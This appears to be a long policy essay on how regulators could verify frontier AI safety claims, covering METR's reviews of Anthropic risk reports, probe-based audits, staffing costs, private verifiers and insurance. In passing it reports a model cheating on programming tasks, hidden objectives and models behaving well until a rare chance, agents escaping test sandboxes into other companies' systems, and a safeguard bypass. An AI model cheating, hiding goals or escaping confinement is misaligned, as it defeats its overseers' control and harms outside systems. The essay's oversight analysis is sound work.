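Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with eight pathways and four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. However, METR was only "uncertain" about one of the four claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own programming tasks, compared with 5 for the previous version, although it had not checked both models in the same way.

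METR also thought that three of the eight pathways relied too heavily on the same assessment of the model's goals. If that assessment missed something, all three arguments would weaken, so Anthropic was still far from the independent arguments it had planned. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed test results about earlier models to Anthropic's case, but METR wrote the published review of the argument.

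METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100% of activity. A company that monitors a tenth of activity can argue that it would probably notice repeated misbehaviour, but it can't make the structural claim that every action passes through the monitor.

The evidence was thinnest on automated research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, for example by speeding up the creation of more capable AI. The model already scored so high on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer showed the upper limit of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

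METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability the employees could choose was "less than 50%". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 49% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero. Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

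METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. In the sabotage review, METR also said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would have no such record. It would have to decide using the evidence that METR found inadequate, or ask for more. Months without an incident are also weak evidence about a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to misbehave.

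### A finding that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two of the report's sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. METR had much more material for its review of the section on automated R&D, and it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point.

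In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

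METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was how Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, scored on standard tests. From these scores alone, METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After reading the findings, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

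METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too.

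His reasons are plausible, but the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a stranger without revealing a model's weights, because the claim it supports is the result of a calculation. METR's 80% figure is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, so another reviewer would need the same access to confirm it and would have to repeat most of the work.

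### How much work the reviews took

| Part of Anthropic's case | Length of METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 | 10 weeks | Unredacted drafts, an internal critique, sample test data, written answers, one employee interview | Check for confidential information |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 3 weeks | Unredacted report, an internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto and redaction |
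| February 2026 report, automated R&D | 7 weeks | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Veto and redaction |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | "Relatively lightweight" | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction |
| August 2026 report, automated R&D | 11 weeks | Test scores of unreleased models, information on how Anthropic trains its models, staff interviews | Redaction |

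METR published dates but no staff hours for the first three reviews, so nobody can calculate a ratio like NuScale's from them. METR (2026) does report that, in related work, one staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. Even if ten people had worked full-time on the eleven-week assessment, they would have spent 4,400 hours, about a fortieth of what the NRC spends on an average reactor design. That is little time for finding the problems METR found. But METR was mostly commenting on an argument, whereas the NRC's staff did their own calculations and had to make a legally binding decision.

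Anthropic has since changed the terms. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

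Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The new terms address the complaint about publication but not the one about authority. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but a regulator would probably not accept an auditor with such ties.

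Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### Risk reports or safety cases?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies concentrate on publishing risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report would compile the significant evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks the evidence can't rule out. It wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about how large the risk is.

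His worry is close to Leveson's about confirmation bias. He thinks the bias would be worse at an AI company, because the company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would want to look as good as possible in the document.

Anthropic's survey supports the worry but also shows that renaming the document doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic called its document a risk report, yet in the survey's most important table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", and it followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR recommended neutral wording, which would help under either name.

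Greenblatt considers the objection that a risk report with no conclusion makes it easier to treat sparse evidence as a reason to go ahead. Evidence about powerful AI will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. Sparse evidence is a reason to pause if the burden of proof is on the developer to show that its model is safe, but a reason to go ahead if critics must show that the model is dangerous.

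He agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he doesn't expect the criticism "that safety case was poorly done" to persuade anyone to act. This political prediction seems right for a reviewer like METR, which found Anthropic's evidence on automated R&D inadequate after the model had already been on the market for months.

A regulator has more leverage over a developer if it can withhold permission. At Darlington, the Board could keep the station shut without proving that the software was dangerous. A regulator with that power can refuse approval when a safety case is weak, which gives the developer a reason to make a better one.

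The developer would also have a stronger reason to hide bad news, so a regulator would need to do as Greenblatt wants for risk reports and have the developer hand over all significant evidence, then argue from it. Greenblatt allows for something similar, a risk report that includes a safety case and criticises it. Ideally, he would have people with no ties to the company write the report. METR tried a version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote the assessment itself.

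### Do laws ask for more than reviewers can see?

Seth and Sankarapu try to measure how far governments' demands exceed what reviewers can check. They examine 21 instruments, made up of 17 laws, codes and guidelines adopted since 2019 and four others for comparison, including a California bill that the governor vetoed.

For each instrument i, they estimate the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes (Aᵢ) and the level that independent reviewers routinely get (Vᵢ). The scale has five levels: testing the model from outside, reading documents about it, partly examining its internals, full access to its weights and training, and inspection by the state. An instrument is green if Vᵢ ≥ Aᵢ, amber if Vᵢ is lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if such arrangements couldn't close it with the tools reviewers now use.

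In their full table, the researchers rate 16 instruments amber and three red, although they report four red in the text. They place Singapore's testing scheme between green and amber because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, and they give a United Nations resolution no rating. The researchers relied on their own judgement for the ratings and compared only four of the 21 instruments with the original legal texts.

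One of those four is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53), which they rate red. They say it requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The accepted evidence is the developer's own account. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit this act and the European Union's code of practice.

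Seth and Sankarapu code this evidence as requiring tests and documents, the two lowest levels of access. Outside reviewers often get that much access already, and METR got more. SB-53 should therefore be rated amber at worst under the study's definition. South Korea's AI law has the same access coding and is rated amber. However, one of the study's diagrams places SB-53's requirement much higher, at access to a model's internals.

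The red rating seems to measure whether tests and documents could support the claims that Seth and Sankarapu think the act assumes, such as the absence of hidden objectives. This is an inference from the duties they list, which are to disclose and to report. They acknowledge that many governments deliberately regulate a company's process because nobody can verify the outcome. The number of red ratings is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap. Their underlying point, that tests can't rule out a hidden objective, doesn't depend on that number.

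### The 72-hour audit

A reviewer looking for a hidden objective needs evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes while it works. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence, the absence of a flag on a single response has a weight of 0.90 to 0.98, while a clean test result has a weight of zero.

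Those figures apply to the kinds of deception in the experiment. In related studies that Anthropic cited for Opus 4, auditors uncovered objectives that researchers had planted in a model. METR found this unsurprising because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought the results provided little evidence about rare or subtle ones.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot audit that would work like this:

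1. The developer claims that the model reliably does something specific in a stated context, such as refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons. The reviewer must be able to test the claim on examples of its own.
2. The developer supplies a probe that detects such requests, an experiment that shows which parts of the model the refusals depend on, and a comparison that shows the mechanism appeared during safety training.
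3. The reviewer repeats all three inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs the model without revealing its weights. An independent body has fixed the minimum scores in advance, and the computing budget is limited to something like one day on one high-end processor.
4. The reviewer publishes the result, even if the evidence fails to reproduce.

They hope that by 2028 a developer could attach a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this type to a filing under the EU's AI Act. The certificate would record the scores and a code that identifies the enclave. The scores would be measured on a sample of inputs and guarantee nothing about others, so this would not be a proof certificate.

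The audit would take three days, much less than any METR review whose length is known, but it would cover only the work that a fixed procedure can do. Somebody would still have to judge whether the reviewer's examples resemble what people will ask, and whether the probe detects the right thing. A developer could also train a model to produce good readings without making it safe. Seth and Sankarapu require three kinds of evidence partly to make this harder.

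Another difficulty is that the rule in step 1 excludes any claim the reviewer can't judge using a set of examples, such as "this model has no hidden objectives." The pilot would therefore provide better evidence about refusals, which reviewers can already test from outside, but it wouldn't directly settle the question that motivates the proposal.

Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some of the experiments could run in enclaves today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of evidence can't yet be obtained for models with 405 billion or more. If the pilot can't make such evidence reproducible, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

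## The staff, money, access and powers that regulators would need

A fixed 72-hour audit needs secure hardware and an engineer who can follow the procedure. Reviewing a proof takes a wider range of people. A regulator can do most of the work only if the law gives it access to the developer's records and machines. Checking the pump's limiter would involve four tasks.

| Task | Skill | Access | Legal power |
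|---|---|---|---|
| Run the proof checker | Software engineering | The certificate and the exact statement it proves | To require a certificate in a format the regulator chooses |
| Confirm that the proof concerns the deployed system | Software and security engineering | Source code, build tools, the machines in use and everything connected to them | To inspect without warning |
| Audit the specification and assumptions | Knowledge of the hazard, plus someone who can read formal notation | Incident records, internal criticism, interviews with staff | To compel answers and refuse approval |
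| Review again after an update | All of the above, for whatever changed | A complete record of changes | To require notice and suspend a version nobody has reviewed |

A regulator can hand some of this work to contractors. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes whether a developer does what its published safety framework promises (compliance) from whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). An examiner can judge compliance against a fixed text, but ARI thinks only the government should decide adequacy. Under this division, a contractor could run the checker and trace the pump's wiring, but the regulator would have to decide whether L is a safe dose.

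Tracing connections matters for AI systems too. Developers test dangerous skills inside a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside world. That structural claim proved false at two companies in 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an OpenAI agent escaped in July through an unknown flaw in a proxy that stores software packages, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left an internet connection open.

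An engineer with a list of connections could have found Anthropic's mistake in advance. At OpenAI, the engineer would have found the proxy but probably not its flaw, unless somebody had attacked the proxy or tried to prove that it confined the agent. In both cases, the engineer would have needed access to the test environment before any product was released.

### What the law lets regulators demand

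The European Commission has the most complete set of powers. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, received extra questions. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's yearly sales.

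The escapes from the sandboxes became the first serious test of these powers. In October, the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 6 November, it sent more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said this was partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Regulators' power to demand records is of little use in cases where the developer never made any.

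In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

A court may also have to decide whether the Act applies at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Even if the courts accept this, the Commission could investigate a sandbox only after it had failed, and checking a structural claim is most useful before then.

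American law is more fragmented. California's SB 53 gives companies and the public a way to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). The whistleblower protections may help reviewers more than the published reports do, because employees know which assumptions a report leaves out. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. ARI counts three states that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but complains that these laws don't guarantee the frameworks are adequate.

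In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, although it had no regular procedure for reviewing models. It acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). The developer therefore had no standard of evidence to meet, and a company that submitted a proof could not have known whether it would help.

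In September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also lists a promise to monitor whether models access systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what went wrong in the sandboxes. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody has the legal power to make it act on the findings.

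None of these laws or agreements requires a formal proof. A regulator that wanted one would need a new rule, or would have to persuade developers that a proof is an easy way to meet an existing duty.

### Budgets and pay

The American government's AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it in 2026. It evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily.

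Published figures for the center's budget differ. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts it at $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million. Congress provided $10 million, and IFP adds $5 million, half of a $10 million loan that covered two years. The second year ended in September, so $10 million is probably the better figure for the center's current budget.

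IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year for a minimal programme and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The President asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsors a bill that would give the center a permanent legal basis and $20 million, although he thinks it will need nearly $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he proposed an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount.

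IFP assumes that each employee earns $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale, and costs about $350,000 once benefits and other running costs are included. Its allowances for further overhead, outside contracts and computing raise the total to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people and $84 million for 185.

Recruiting these staff may be harder than funding their salaries. IFP says the center would have to pay senior researchers more than the standard scale allows, which requires special hiring authority. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that people who can evaluate models could easily earn more in industry, and he suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute notes in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates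 go into government. ARI proposes housing the examiners in an organisation that already has special pay powers, such as a national laboratory.

Britain has spent more than the United States. ABC News reports that the American center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK AI Security Institute. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the number of years this covers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that £40 million will go to a new unit that investigates incidents involving rogue agents. The institute tests leading models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers to grant it. The EU's AI Office has that power,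 and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Virkkunen said the office was analysing the companies' replies, but ECO's report doesn't give the number of staff doing this.

Budget totals also don't show whether an agency employs anyone who can read a formal specification. IFP wants the center to work with researchers on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, but doesn't mention formal verification. This gap may be fairly cheap to close, at least for reading specifications, since the regulator's consultant at Darlington did it in a month or two. Experts who can repair a large proof after a change are much scarcer, but the developer would have to employ them.

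A regulator's staff must also be free to report unwelcome findings. The government hired and fired a director of the American center within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its evaluations. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior officials will work for two White House advisers. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics told ABC News that it could let the White House alter or mute findings. Either way, a developer or a foreign regulator would have less reason to trust a favorable review from the center while its evaluations remain unpublished.

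### A staffing estimate

The number of reviewers a regulator needs depends on five inputs. Let R be the number of full reviews a year, d the person-days each one takes, U the number of updates, u the person-days per update, and W the days one person works in a year. Then

reviewers = (R × d + U × u) / W

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews a year (R) | 10 | 20 |
| Person-days per review (d) | 220 | 2,750 |
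| Updates a year (U) | 50 | 200 |
| Person-days per update (u) | 5 | 50 |
| Working days per person (W) | 220 | 220 |
| **Reviewers** | **11** | **295** |
| **Annual cost at $454,000 per post** | **$5 million** | **$134 million** |

Both cases are illustrations rather than forecasts. The low case assumes five developers, each with two new models and ten updates a year. Four people spend eleven weeks, the length of METR's longest review of Anthropic, on every full review. The high case assumes ten developers, each with two new models and twenty updates a year. Ten people spend eleven weeks on each of the five subjects that ARI wants safety frameworks to cover: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Neither case includes support staff, and IFP's ratios imply one support post for every six to ten technical posts.

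The number of reviewers needed depends most on the person-days per review. Changing only that input to its high value raises the low case from 11 reviewers to 126. Doubling the number of reviews raises the low case to 21, as does allowing fifty days per update instead of five. Quadrupling the number of updates raises it to 15.

The input d also has the least evidence behind it. If each of the twenty reviews in the high case took as much staff time as American nuclear regulators spend on an average reactor design, the regulator would need about 2,000 people for those reviews alone.

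Formal proofs would save time mostly on updates. Suppose 150 of the 200 updates in the high case leave the specification and its assumptions unchanged. For each of these, the developer submits a new certificate, and the regulator spends half a day running the checker and comparing software versions. The work on updates then falls from 10,000 person-days to 2,575, and the regulator needs 262 reviewers instead of 295. To save much more, proofs would have to shorten the full reviews, in which reviewers spend most of their time looking for hazards and questioning assumptions.

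Developers could fund the regulator through fees, as reactor designers do. ARI would regulate only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. The regulator would spend $13.4 million a year per developer in the high case, or about 13% of that minimum, and about 1% in the low case. Most of these companies spend far more than the minimum on building their models. Recruiting reviewers looks harder than raising the money, since 295 is about thirteen times as many people as the American center can pay now.

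### Private verifiers

One response to the shortage is to let private companies do the reviewing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators. The government licenses these regulators and holds them responsible for safety. Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of such schemes argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and can't rewrite rules quickly enough, while competing private verifiers would stay closer to the technology.

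American states have started to set up schemes for independent AI verifiers. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January. These organisations must have suitable expertise and methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the final amendments, described them as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system exceeds the law's minimum requirements. CIO Dive reports that a second new California law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards of independence. Connecticut will allow up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their certificates will help a company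 in court but not fully protect it.

LawAI objects that under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Verifiers competing for business would then gain by pleasing developers, who may prefer a quick approval to a careful one.

Letting developers choose their verifier causes problems even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw, and each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If the government assigns one verifier, the flaw has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer can try each verifier until one approves, the flaw gets through unless all five catch it, a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Requiring developers to disclose every failed assessment would remove much of this advantage, if the regulator can enforce the requirement.

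As further safeguards, ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund controlled by the regulator, which would use it to pay the verifiers. A verifier could earn only a limited share of its income from any one developer and would have to rotate. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each subject, and the government would assign another.

The income cap is difficult to apply to a very small industry. If a verifier's income comes equally from five developers, each provides 20%, and a lower cap would force the verifier to find other kinds of customers. ARI says the cap should reflect the size of the market. It also says that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, and that one may never emerge, so government examiners should do all the work at first and always keep a share of it. They could then repeat a sample of the private work to see whether the results agree.

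This seems better than relying on private verifiers from the start. A regulator that has never done a review would struggle to tell a good private review from a bad one. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX shows how much can go wrong when specialists lose track of work they delegated.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that House members introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model should be released. Developers would have to undergo audits, but a weak safety case would not by itself delay a release. Sexton also compares verifiers with direct review by the American center, which could use classified information more easily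 but may be slow and subject to White House interference.

### Insurers

LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges the danger must pay for the damage out of its own capital, so unlike an auditor, it loses money by being too lenient. It can charge more for a poorly designed system and refuse to cover a very dangerous one. It would also have reason to value a proof that rules out a common kind of loss, since that would lower expected claims.

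This works less well for the largest risks, because an insurer can't lose more than the policy pays or more than it owns. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $50 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and even an inspection that removed the whole risk would save it no more than that. A full review in the high case costs about $5.7 million, so the insurer would lose money by paying for it, even though the review would be well worth its cost to the public.

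Insurers also normally set prices from records of past losses. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so insurers would have to rely on the same expert judgement as a regulator. Compulsory insurance therefore suits frequent, limited harms, such as a medical product that sometimes gives the wrong dose, better than disasters that might happen once.

### Examiners inside the company

A regulator could also place its own staff inside the developer. Six people from METR already have something like employees' access at Anthropic, but only at the company's invitation. ARI wants a permanent team of government examiners, modelled on the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. The examiners would review the company's safety practices while other officials tested the models. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company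 has not responded, and inspection can reveal that the company never ran the tests.

Resident examiners would probably shorten each review. Much of the work on Anthropic's Opus 4 report went into questioning staff. An examiner who works in the building would already know many of the answers and could ask nearby staff about the rest. She could also search test logs herself. The public knows about Anthropic's three incidents because the company searched its own records and published the result. A regulator that could only send questions would have depended on the company for that search.

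Examiners may come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict moves between examiners and developers. But after each rotation, the new examiners would have to learn how the company works from the beginning. The restrictions would also make it difficult to recruit people for short tours of duty, since few researchers would accept a two-year government job that kept them from working for the main employers in their field afterward.

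### Automated compliance and automated review

AI systems could prepare much of the evidence. They could record every change to a product, repair any proofs those changes broke and draft the safety case. This would reduce the developer's costs and could make frequent certification practical for products that change every week.

Automation could also overwhelm the people who have to read the results. If a company can generate a document as long as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in an afternoon, it can file one with every update. ARI proposes a test for whether people really supervise automated research. Part of the test is whether a supervisor receives too much output, too quickly, to assess it properly. It would make sense to apply the same test to a regulator's staff.

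Regulators could reasonably let AI do the reviewing where a simple program can confirm the result, such as checking a proof certificate, comparing a rebuilt program with the installed one or searching logs for connections that shouldn't exist. AI could also look for problems that people then confirm, like the security holes Christiano wants AI to search for. False alarms would take people some time to check, but a real find may prevent an accident.

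A regulator would need much stronger evidence to let an AI system approve filings by itself. If people rechecked 60 of its approvals, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, it could still be wrong in up to 5% of cases, by the 3/n rule. To show that it's wrong less than once in a thousand approvals, people would have to recheck 3,000 and find no mistakes. At half a day each, that would take almost seven person-years, and they would have to start again whenever the regulator replaced the model.

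If the developer and the regulator review a filing with the same model, or with models that had similar training, the second review adds little because it is likely to miss the same flaws as the first. A developer with access to the regulator's model can also revise a filing until the model approves it, whether or not the product has become safer. The regulator can keep its model secret, but people who don't work for the developer would still need to read some of the filings.
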